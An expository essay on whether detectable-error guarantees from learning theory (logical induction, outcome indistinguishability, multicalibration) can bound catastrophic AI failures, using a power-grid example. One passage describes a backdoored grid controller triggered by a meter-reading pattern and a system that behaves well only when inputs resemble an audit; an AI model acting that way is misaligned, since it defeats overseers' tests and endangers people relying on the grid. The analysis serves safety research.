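# Whether guarantees against efficiently detectable errors can bound catastrophic AI behaviour

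## What is a guarantee against efficiently detectable errors, and why settle for one?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what a program can infer from data and how reliable those inferences are. Its theorems usually guarantee that the learner's errors stay below a certain bound if the data meet certain conditions. Many of the classical guarantees assume that the process generating the data is among the hypotheses the learner began with. Other theorems drop that assumption and guarantee something weaker, that no efficient test in a stated class can reveal more than a stated amount of error in the learner. Such a theorem is a detectable-error guarantee. A test is efficient if it runs within a stated computational budget, usually polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

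It is unclear whether such a guarantee limits the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible outcome whose harm exceeds what later good performance can make up for. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year on a power grid, and in about one situation in a million a wrong decision causes an irreversible collapse. The operator wants the yearly chance of collapse below 1%. If each decision causes a collapse with probability *p*, independently of the others, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, so *p* must be below about 1 in 100 million. Since the dangerous situation comes up about once a year, the system may mishandle it at most about one time in a hundred. A system that always mishandled it but made no other errors would have an error rate of one in a million and a 63% chance of causing a collapse within the year.

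### Realizability

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible run of observations. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight, then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that made the incoming observations likely. Realizability is the assumption that the true process is in the set and has a prior weight above zero. Game theorists call the same property a grain of truth. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* restates the standard result that, for a countable set of hypotheses, the learner converges on the true hypothesis with probability one if the set contains it, but can stay wrong forever if it doesn't.

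*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses two cartoon characters to explain why a real agent cannot count on this. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and his mind is big enough to hold every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than it, and a complete model of her world would have to contain a complete model of herself. The grid system is in Emmy's position. Its own switching decisions change the loads it has to forecast, and so do the reactions of operators, traders and other automated controllers.

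Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard theoretical agent, is an agent like Alexei. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it always has more computing power than its environment. That advantage disappears if the environment contains a second AIXI, because the environment is then uncomputable too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that any analysis that assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, then no longer applies. In games the assumption can even be contradictory. Two rock-paper-scissors players who are both trying to win cannot both predict each other better than chance.

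A known repair for this last problem uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines of their own kind and randomise whenever a definite answer would create a paradox. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think highly of the resulting version of AIXI, which faces a realizable problem, but they consider its assumption of unbounded computation a serious limitation.

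More hardware does not obviously help. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, model an agent as an automaton running inside a finite patch of a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life. In this model, the environment has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. This does not prove that every small agent lacks a correct hypothesis about its environment. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent might know the correct physics and initial conditions but be unable to work out what follows from them. But a Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to each observation, and a hypothesis whose consequences nobody can compute provides no usable probabilities.

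Statisticians reach much the same conclusion from practice. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of what happens when the true process is outside the model, Jewson (2026) says that the textbook assumptions about priors and likelihoods almost never hold in real analyses.

### What Bayesian learning still delivers

Bayesian learning does keep one property when realizability fails. Treat each hypothesis *h* as an expert issuing forecasts, and let $w_h$ be its prior weight. The learner's probability for a whole sequence of observations $x$ is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, and an average of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them:

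$$\xi(x) = \sum_{h'} w_{h'}\, h'(x) \;\ge\; w_h\, h(x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the bound, which *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives in the same way:

$$-\log \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log h(x) + \log\frac{1}{w_h}$$

The quantity $-\log \xi(x)$ is the learner's total log loss. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right throughout, and it grows without limit as the probability given to the actual sequence shrinks. So the learner's total loss exceeds that of expert *h* by at most log(1/prior of *h*). For an expert with a prior of one in a million, this is about 20 bits, whether the sequence has a thousand entries or a trillion. The derivation assumes nothing about where $x$ came from. Demski and Garrabrant call this relative bounded loss, and they use it to argue that AIXI need not assume a computable world, because its forecasts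 do nearly as well as those of any computable forecaster, whatever the world is like.

The bound limits only the total loss, however, so a single prediction can still be badly wrong. Suppose one expert, with a prior of one in a million, agrees with all the others about the grid except in one rare situation, where it predicts collapse with certainty and the others predict none. Until that situation arises, its predictions match the others', so its weight stays at one in a million. When the situation arises, the learner puts the probability of collapse at about one in a million, and the grid collapses. The learner's loss exceeds this expert's by 20 bits, exactly what the theorem allows.

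### What fails

Demski and Garrabrant list problems that a bound on prediction loss does not rule out. The posterior (the weights after updating) can oscillate forever. Probabilities may be uncalibrated, so that events given a 60% chance do not happen 60% of the time. The learner may also make bad estimates of a mean or of latent variables (quantities it never observes directly), and it may get the causal structure wrong.

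A fair coin is enough to produce several of these. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen (2017) considers an agent who assumes that the coin has a marked bias towards either heads or tails. As tosses accumulate, the agent's posterior probability for a heads bias ends up near 0 or near 1, each with probability one half, so the agent becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis.

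A learner might see tosses of a fair coin but consider only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 60% or that it is 40%. If the learner starts with even odds, the odds favouring 60% over 40% are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for either heads or tails is ordinary, and it yields odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 for the corresponding hypothesis. In a long enough run the lead keeps changing sides, so the learner keeps switching from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. Its forecast is close to 60% or 40% on almost every toss, although heads come up half the time. Autzen notes that the problem looks milder when one false hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other, because the posterior then settles on the closer one.

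Settling for the closest model has its own problems. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss from using the model instead of the truth. Jewson's review reports that the posterior concentrates on the closest model but with the wrong spread, so a nominal 95% interval may not cover its target 95% of the time, and more data generally does not fix this. A single outlier can also change the estimates greatly, because a model's log loss goes to infinity as its probability for an observed event goes to zero.

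To see how a learner can get causal structure wrong, suppose two transformers overheat together because of a fault that no hypothesis in the set includes. The learner can forecast either temperature well from the other, but it may do so with a model in which the first transformer heats the second. If an operator then cools the first to protect the second, the second will still overheat.

Demski and Garrabrant report that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability. One of those results concerns Thompson sampling, a rule under which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what this rule does when an agent has two models and both are wrong. In their example, a firm has two theories of demand,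 one implying that a high price is best and the other a low one. If each price produces sales data that favour the theory behind it, the firm locks into one price, possibly the worse one. If the data instead count against that theory, the firm switches between the two prices forever. When the firm locks into the worse price or keeps switching, its regret (how much worse it does in total than it would with the best price) grows in proportion to time.

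### The general form of the replacement

Even prediction is less secure than the bounded-loss theorem suggests. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI whose universal mixture predicts both an agent's actions and its observations. They consider binary sequences in which the odd bits are actions, the even bits are observations, and each even bit copies the bit before it. If an adversary picks the odd bits, the mixture can fail to learn the copying rule, meaning its probability for the copied bit never settles at 1. A simple comparison of neighbouring bits would reveal the error. The theorem still holds because it compares total losses, and the mixture makes up on the odd bits what it loses on the even ones. The case is somewhat artificial. The original AIXI does learn the rule, because its mixture takes the actions as given and predicts only the observations. A normalised version of the variant's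 mixture learns it too. The odd bits also have to be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether an agent choosing its own actions would ever generate such a sequence.

That suggests asking whether any quick computation can detect a learner's errors, instead of whether the truth is among its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant reach this idea through betting. The traditional defence of Bayesian probability is that nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets on which the Bayesian is certain to lose. But only someone who knows every consequence of their beliefs can rule out every Dutch book, so one can weaken the requirement to cover only bets that rest on quick computations. This weaker requirement leads to logical inductors, which are sequences of probability assignments that no efficient trader can exploit.

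Every guarantee of this kind has three parts: a class of efficient tests, a tolerance ε (the amount or share of error that it still permits), and a data sequence or distribution on which the promise holds. The version in Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, is the easiest to write down. Draw a case *i* from the real distribution. Pair it either with its real outcome $o_i^*$ or with a simulated outcome $\tilde o_i$ drawn from the predictor's stated probability. For every test *A* in the class,

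$$\left|\Pr[A(i, o_i^*) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde o_i) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

This means that no test in the class distinguishes real outcomes from the predictor's simulated ones with an advantage greater than ε. The condition requires neither a correct predictor nor realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses considered, which can fail without anyone being able to tell. Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor meeting the condition exists for any real distribution. The main reason to settle for this guarantee is that a learner can meet it even in a world too big for it to model.

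A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of the chapter in which Demski and Garrabrant discuss realizability, objected that theories using this standard always place the ideal reasoner a level above the strategies it competes with. In logical induction, for instance, the competing strategies run in polynomial time, while the inductor itself may run slower than that. Another reader replied that a formal ideal is worth having even if nobody can run it. Some researchers want a stronger guarantee than that any remaining errors are undetectable. They include the developers of infra-Bayesianism, which replaces single probability distributions with sets of them and plans for the worst case in the set.

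### How a catastrophe gets past it

A failure can go undetected because it is rare. Suppose the grid system relies on a predictor that is accurate except in situations with total probability δ. Real and simulated outcomes then follow the same distribution everywhere else, so no test of the kind Dwork and colleagues define, efficient or not, can show a gap larger than δ. On the grid, δ is one in a million. A guarantee with ε at one in a thousand, which would be demanding by most standards, allows a gap a thousand times larger than that, so it can hold even if the predictor is always wrong in the situation that matters.

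A failure can also go undetected because recognising it would take far more computation or expertise than the overseer has. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the cases are certain to turn out one way and half the other, and no efficient observer can tell the halves apart. A predictor that assigns a probability of 1/2 to every case passes every efficient test, and they regard it as the best that feasible computation can do. A user who sees 1/2 at least knows that the risk is high. If the dangerous cases are one in a million and equally hard to pick out, the predictor that passes assigns every case a probability of one in a million, and the operator has no reason to treat the dangerous ones differently from the rest. Shrinking ε does not help, because the overseer still has no test that can recognise the failure.

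Finally, somebody may have hidden the failure where the available tests would miss it. A contractor could train the grid system to open the wrong breakers on one particular pattern of meter readings, or the system itself could behave well whenever its inputs resemble an audit. We then can't infer how often the pattern will occur in use from how often it occurs in the test data. Anyone who knows the pattern can produce it whenever they like, so the figure of one dangerous situation in a million no longer limits the risk of failure.

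## What does logical induction promise about cheaply computable patterns?

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) turned the weakened Dutch-book requirement into a precise criterion. They were mainly interested in uncertainty about logic. Someone who knows exactly how a program works may still not know what it will output, because running it takes too long. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true claim about the digits of π, a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

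The power grid's operator could face the same problem. Suppose a program simulates the control system under load pattern number *n*, and the simulations take longer as *n* grows. The code already determines whether simulation *n* ends in a collapse, but the operator wants a probability long before the run finishes.

### The criterion

A logical inductor assigns every sentence a price between $0 and $1 each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 14 cents on "simulation 7 ends in a collapse" represents a probability of 14%. Anyone may buy or sell shares at the current prices.

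The facts come from a deductive process, a computable list of sentences that grows each day but is finite on any given day. In Garrabrant and colleagues' standard example, the list on day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The operator's list could be a log of finished simulations. The sentences could also describe something non-mathematical, such as the pixels in a webcam image, though Garrabrant and colleagues leave that case to later work.

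A trader is a rule that produces a set of orders each day. The orders may depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is efficient if it can write down its orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. Continuity is required because some sentences refer to their own prices, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy this sentence at every price under 50 cents and sell it at every other price, it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

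It remains to define winning. The deductive process never settles some sentences, so one cannot simply wait for every share to pay out. Instead, the definition values a trader's holdings in every world that is plausible on day *n*. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the list so far. Write $T_i$ for the trader's orders on day *i*, including the cash paid or received, and $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ for the value of a set of holdings in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader's plausible net worth, over all days, is the set

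$$\left\{\; \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \;\right\}$$

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below and unbounded above, meaning that the trader can lose at most a fixed sum but its possible winnings have no limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

Under this definition, a trader can also gain by finding inconsistent prices for sentences that will never be settled. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

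### A trader that profits from a missed pattern

Suppose simulation *n* ends in a collapse exactly when *n* is a multiple of seven, and the result arrives on day 2*n*. The market prices a collapse at 14 cents every time. These prices are right on average, because one simulation in seven ends in a collapse.

A trader can still make money from them. On day 7 it buys a share in a collapse on simulation 7 for 14 cents. The share pays $1 when the result arrives on day 14, for a profit of 86 cents. The trader then buys a share for simulation 14, which pays on day 28, then one for simulation 28, and so on, holding only one unsettled share at a time. Its net worth never falls below minus 14 cents in any plausible world, and its profits grow without limit because there are infinitely many multiples of seven. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

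To satisfy the continuity condition, the trader could buy a full share at any price up to 80 cents, a shrinking fraction of a share between 80 and 90 cents, and nothing at 90 cents or above. Raising the price of these collapses to 90 cents would stop this trader, but others would keep buying up to 99 or 99.9 cents. Only a price that approaches $1 on the multiples of seven stops them all. Traders who sell force the price towards zero on the other simulations.

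### How one algorithm holds off every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that, for every deductive process, some market satisfies the criterion. This isn't obvious, because there are infinitely many efficient traders.

*Logical Induction* starts with a single trader. The trader's orders depend continuously on the prices, so the paper can use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unmoved. The map used here raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of each sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. At the unmoved point, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither trade makes money in any world. A computer can only approximate this point, by searching through fractions, but it can get close enough to keep the trader's gain on day *n* to at most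 $2^{-n}$ dollars, so the total gain never reaches $1.

The next step is to merge all efficient traders into one. The algorithm runs through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, a list that includes every efficient trader at least once. It gives each trader a budget of $1, and also runs copies of it with budgets of $2, $3 and so on. If a copy's orders could push its losses past its budget in some plausible world, the algorithm scales them down. A copy that was never in danger of this trades exactly as the original would. The combined trader's orders on day *n* are

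$$F_n = \sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, B_n^{k,b}$$

where $B^{k,b}$ is trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, which keeps each day's sum computable.

The budgets limit what each copy can lose, and with these weights the losses add up to at most $2. If some trader could win without limit, one of its copies would too. The combined trader's share of those winnings, however small, would also be unlimited, so it would exploit the market. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1 in total, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

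Those two figures also imply an explicit limit that the paper does not state. A copy's winnings multiplied by its weight must be less than 3 dollars, so trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars wins less than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars.

### What follows from the criterion

*Logical Induction* proves most of its theorems by showing that if the property failed, some efficient trader would get rich. For example, the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The Bayesian with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin would lose money to such a trader, because its probabilities never settle. A logical inductor's limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0.

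A slow reasoner could achieve that much by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor can also assign high probability to theorems before their proofs are found. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, then the probability the inductor assigns to $\varphi_n$ on day *n* tends to 1, however long the proof of $\varphi_n$ takes to find. Suppose the control program always outputs one of three safe settings, but no general proof of this exists. Someone can still prove each single case by running the program. For large enough *n*, a logical inductor will assign a probability near 1 to "the output on input *n* is a safe setting" by day *n*, even if running the program on that input would take centuries.

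The axioms cannot prove that the output is safe on *every* input, and a logical inductor's probability for a sentence the axioms cannot prove converges to a value below 1. The inductor can therefore assign a probability near 1 to safety in each case in turn, even though its probability that the output is safe in all cases does not approach 1.

Some sequences of sentences have no pattern that an efficient computation can find. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency *p* if its sentences are true with long-run frequency *p* on every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the market's own prices. On such a sequence, the price on day *n* tends to *p*. For example, let $d_n$ be the digit of π at a position given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for anyone to compute the digit by day *n*. If these digits are unpredictable,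 the price of "$d_n$ is a 7" tends to 10%.

Under the calibration theorem, the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80% tends to 80%, provided that the proportion converges. The paper gives an example in which it does not converge. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster are true or false together, depending on whether a remote digit of π is even. The reasonable price for each sentence is 50%. But the tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, and after it a reasoner who priced everything at 50% will look either far too cautious or far too confident. Here the theorem guarantees only that the calibration keeps returning to roughly the right value. On the grid, a design fault that affected a billion simulated cases at once would have the same effect.

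The guarantee is stronger when feedback is prompt. If an efficient computation can determine the outcome of each earlier case before the next price is due, the average bias tends to zero.

Logical inductors can also handle sentences about themselves, which matters for a system whose forecasts affect the outcome. The price of the sentence "my price today is below 80 cents" converges to 80 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

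### Why the criterion cannot bound a single event

All of these results concern what happens in the limit, so they imply little about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a theorem called closure under finite perturbations. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices on the 23rd day are ruined, for instance by setting them all to zero.

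To prove this, suppose a trader exploits the ruined market. One can write the ruined prices for day 23 into the program of a second trader, so that it treats the original market as if it had those prices that day. From day 24 onwards the two traders place the same orders at the same prices. Their net worths can therefore differ only by a fixed amount, so if one has unlimited winnings and limited losses, the other does too.

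The logical induction criterion alone implies no non-trivial bound on prices over the first thousand days, or the first billion, because a logical inductor remains one after arbitrary changes to its prices on any finite number of days. For example, suppose simulation 23 will end in a collapse. The criterion doesn't guarantee that a logical inductor will give that collapse a probability of at least 1% on day 23, because setting that one price to zero in any logical inductor produces another logical inductor. The criterion alone therefore can't bound the chance of an irreversible event within the life of a power grid, since that chance can depend on the prices on a finite number of days.

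Increasing the bet to reflect the harm does not help. A trader who foresees the collapse could buy a million shares instead of one and win nearly a million dollars from a market that priced the collapse at zero. The criterion would still allow this, because it forbids only unlimited winnings.

The criterion does constrain the probabilities of rare events if they keep happening. If grid collapses kept happening forever at unpredictable intervals, a market could not keep pricing them at zero, because a trader could buy a share for nothing every day and collect $1 at each collapse. But this depends on the grid still existing to collapse again, and a person who has hidden a failure in its control system may need to trigger it only once.

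The algorithm does somewhat better than the bare criterion because it limits a trader's winnings to $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. But for the first trader on the list, with a budget of $1, the limit is $12, and the market loses only $1 on a confident error about a single share. For the tenth trader, the limit is over $6,000. The Bayesian bound on log loss is much tighter. An expert with a prior weight of one in a million can outperform the learner by at most 20 bits, whereas a trader with that weight in the algorithm could win up to about $3 million, enough for about three million confident errors.

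Logical induction also gives no useful general rate of convergence. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable formula can take any theorem and any margin of error and give a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. If such a formula existed, a program could use it to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. The program would search for a proof of the sentence while also looking, for smaller and smaller margins, for a day after the one the formula gives when the price is still too low. If the sentence is a theorem, the program eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 1, so the program eventually finds such a day. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this question for arithmetic. Rates may still exist for narrower classes of sentences, and other parts of learning theory do have guarantees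 that hold after a stated number of observations.

Slower feedback delays learning further. In the earlier example, the result of simulation *n* arrived on day 2*n*. If it arrived on day $2^n$ instead, the trader's first share would pay on day 128. The trader would buy its next share on day 133, and that share would pay after about $10^{40}$ days. The trader could hold several unsettled shares at once, but it must keep the total at risk below a fixed sum. The market would still learn the pattern eventually, since the theorem holds however slow the simulations are. But learning could take this long for failures that take a lot of computation to recognise.

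### From prices to actions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that makes choices, which a logical inductor does not. In each round the agent picks an option from a finite set, estimates its reward as $\alpha_t^e$, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option in each round and gives a promised reward $h_t^e$.

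The agent must meet two conditions. Its estimates may not exceed its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\alpha_t^e - r_t\right) \le 0$$

It must also have grounds for ignoring any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. To get them, the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation in a set *M* of test rounds and keeps a record of how the rewards compared with the promises:

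$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} \left(r_t - h_t^e\right)$$

If the hypothesis outbids the agent infinitely often, this record must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent turns it down. Oesterheld and colleagues summarise this as a requirement to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, although a hypothesis that outbids the agent only finitely often needs no test.

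Their example of betting on π shows why the two conditions work together. In each round, the agent can take a known payment $x_t$ or a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends taking $x_t$ and promises a reward of $x_t$. That promise is always met, so the agent can't reject the hypothesis forever, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis recommends taking the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the digits are unpredictable, taking them earns more on average than promised, so the agent's estimate must also rise to about 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must then earn at least the larger of the two amounts on average. To do so, it must take the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the known payment when $x_t$ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

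The agent loses little by testing here because a bad round loses at most one unit of reward. Suppose the grid system chooses each day between normal operation, which earns 0.9, and switching off its protective relays, which causes a one-day blackout and earns zero. One hypothesis recommends switching them off every day and predicts a reward of 1. The agent can test this hypothesis on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the first million days it would run 20 tests and lose 18 of the 900,000 units that normal operation would have earned. The hypothesis's record drops by 1 with each test, and the agent is free to ignore the hypothesis on all other days.

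Suppose instead that the first test destroys the grid, and every reward after that is zero whatever the agent does. The agent can lower its estimates towards zero and, without losing any reward, keep testing any hypothesis that still promises substantially more. Those tests will all fail, so the agent meets both conditions. An agent that never touches the relays, earns 0.9 every day and estimates 0.9 violates the coverage condition, because it turns down a higher promise every day without ever having tested it. Raising its estimate to 1 wouldn't help, because it would then overestimate by 0.1 every day. Under this theory, the agent that destroyed the grid is rational and the one that kept it running is irrational.

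The definitions don't specify when the first test must happen. An agent could satisfy the definitions without testing the relays for a billion days, but it couldn't leave the relays alone forever. The theory therefore doesn't predict an early disaster.

Lasting harm is a separate difficulty. Oesterheld and colleagues aim for myopic choice, which means choosing the option with the highest reward in the present round, regardless of the consequences for later rounds. If switching off the relays gave a reward of 0.95 today and destroyed the grid overnight, switching them off would be the myopically best choice.

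The theory allows one to remove the dangerous hypotheses from the set that the agent has to consider, but then somebody has to know in advance which actions are irreversible. A mentor, a trusted source that the agent may ask which action to take, could supply that knowledge, but this would require further assumptions.

### A theory of belief or a safety bound?

It would be unfair to treat this as a refutation of logical induction, because Garrabrant and colleagues state that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare their algorithm with Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal method for predicting data, and describe their own as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Their main claim is that a single criterion yields many of the properties that philosophers and mathematicians had separately asked of good reasoning about logic, and so captures part of what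 good reasoning is. On that view, closure under finite perturbations is fairly harmless, just as a mathematician who has one terrible day and then recovers is still a good mathematician.

Oesterheld and colleagues defend their theory of action in a similar way. They argue that no theory can tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing time on any problem it meets, and that one has to settle for an agent that learns to do well over a long sequence of problems. For example, an agent that bets on digits of π can start with the wrong odds, as long as it eventually reaches the right ones.

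This is a good defence of both theories as accounts of rationality, but it gives the grid operator nothing to rely on in the meantime. *Logical Induction* expresses the hope that engineers will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate their approximations to an algorithm that behaves well in principle. For a system that can do irreversible damage, an engineer would also need to know how long the good behaviour takes to arrive and what the system may do before then. The paper also acknowledges that the algorithm can't direct its effort towards a chosen question, so an operator who cares about one particular collapse can't make it spend more computation on that one.

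Later critics have questioned the criterion even as a theory of belief. Suppose a market starts with the prices to which a logical inductor would converge, and never changes them. These prices give every theorem a probability of 1 and are perfectly consistent, but an efficient trader can exploit them. Roughly, the trader takes a series of yes-or-no questions that the axioms leave open and builds a growing conjunction of answers, each time adding whichever answer gives the conjunction the lower price. Each conjunction costs at most half as much as the one before, so buying a share in every one costs at most $1 in total. In the world where all the chosen answers are true, every share is worth $1, so the trader's possible winnings have no limit. A market that has the final probabilities from the start therefore fails the criterion, even though a logical inductor whose prices are ruined for one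 day still passes. One can reply that prices that never move don't model learning, and that the problem affects only questions that no proof will ever settle, but the example does show that meeting the criterion is different from being accurate.

Critics also object that the criterion refers to one particular deductive process, so prices tailored to that process in advance could satisfy it through foreknowledge, without any learning. Requiring a method to succeed for every deductive process would fix this, and the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues already meets that requirement. But the stricter requirement still doesn't guarantee good prices on any single day, since a method that meets it would still do so if its prices on day 23 were replaced with bad ones.

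## What do outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration promise on finite data?

The logical induction criterion doesn't limit how long prices can take to become good, but computer scientists studying the fairness of risk scores have proved guarantees for finite data. Once the user picks a class of efficient tests and a tolerance ε, a theorem gives the number of observations a learner needs to build a predictor that passes every test in the class.

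A predictor gives each case $i$ a probability $\tilde p_i$ that some event will happen, such as a patient surviving for five years or a grid collapsing within the hour. Nobody can observe the true probability $p_i^*$, only whether the event happened. $p_i^*$ may be 0 or 1 in every case, according to a rule too complex for any computer to apply.

### Being right about groups

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a class of groups that a quick computation can recognise, such as "all hours in which the temperature is above 35°C". A predictor is multiaccurate if its average prediction is right, up to ε, on every group *S* in the class:

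$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}[\,p_i^* \mid i \in S\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\tilde p_i \mid i \in S\,] \,\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

A predictor can meet this condition with very bad individual predictions. Suppose every transformer on the grid has a 50% chance of needing repair this year, and the predictor assigns each one either 0% or 100% by coin toss. The average prediction for any large group with a simple description will be close to the correct 50%, although every individual prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

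Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stricter condition, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It sorts the members of each group by their predictions. For every group *S*, and every value *v* that the predictor uses often enough within *S*,

$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}[\,p_i^* \mid \tilde p_i = v,\ i \in S\,] - v \,\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

If the predictor gives some transformers in a group an 80% chance of needing repair, about 80% of them must need it. The coin-tossing predictor fails because half the transformers it put at 0% need repair. The condition covers only values predicted "often enough" within the group, since a learner would otherwise need data on arbitrarily small subsets. The exempt values together cover at most a share ε of any group.

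### What a test may look at

Outcome indistinguishability is defined by tests instead of groups. As before, a test *A* receives a case with either its real outcome $o_i^*$ or a simulated one. For example, a regulator auditing the grid's predictor might try to tell real records from simulated ones. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it accepts real outcomes and how often it accepts simulated ones, and it must not exceed ε. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to the predictor. In the table, *s* is the size of the largest test in the class, in logic gates, *q* is the number of times a test may query the predictor, and *d* is the number of bits that describe a case.

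| Access | What the regulator gets | Matching group condition | Predictor size that always suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cases and outcomes | Multiaccuracy | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample | Also the prediction for each case on record | Multicalibration | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle | Predictions for any other cases the regulator asks about | – | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code | The predictor's program | – | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

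Multiaccuracy matches the level without access because any group yields a test and any test yields groups. For a group *S*, let $A_S$ be the test that accepts when the case is in *S* and the event happens. Writing $\Delta$ for its advantage,

$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}[\,p_i^* \mid i \in S\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\tilde p_i \mid i \in S\,] \,\Big| = \frac{\Delta}{\Pr[i \in S]}$$

In the other direction, any test defines two groups, the cases it would accept if the event happened and the cases it would accept if it did not. If a predictor is accurate to within ε/2 on both groups, the test's advantage is at most ε. The match between sample access and multicalibration works the same way, with the prediction as an extra input. In both translations, recognising a group takes about as much computation as running the corresponding test.

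Oracle access adds power only because the regulator can choose its queries after seeing the case. Dwork and colleagues prove that a regulator who queries the predictor beforehand, and keeps only a short summary of the results, can do no more than a slightly larger class of tests with sample access. Querying after seeing the case helps because the regulator can compare the prediction for that case with predictions for related ones.

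This gain makes the predictor much harder to build. With ε at 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000, so at the first two levels the predictor is about 10,000 times larger than the tests, up to a constant. At the oracle level 10,000 appears in the exponent, and at the code level in the exponent of an exponent. Dwork and colleagues give evidence that exponential growth is unavoidable at the oracle level. They arrange the cases in a series of steps. On the first step the outcomes follow a moderately hard function, and on each later step they follow a harder one that is easy to compute given answers from the step before. A test can therefore check a hard step with little computation by querying the predictor about the previous step. But a predictor that passes on every step has to compute the hardest function itself, without such answers to look up. If a standard conjecture about counting cliques (sets of points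 in a network that are all linked to each other) holds, no predictor much smaller than $d^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ can pass.

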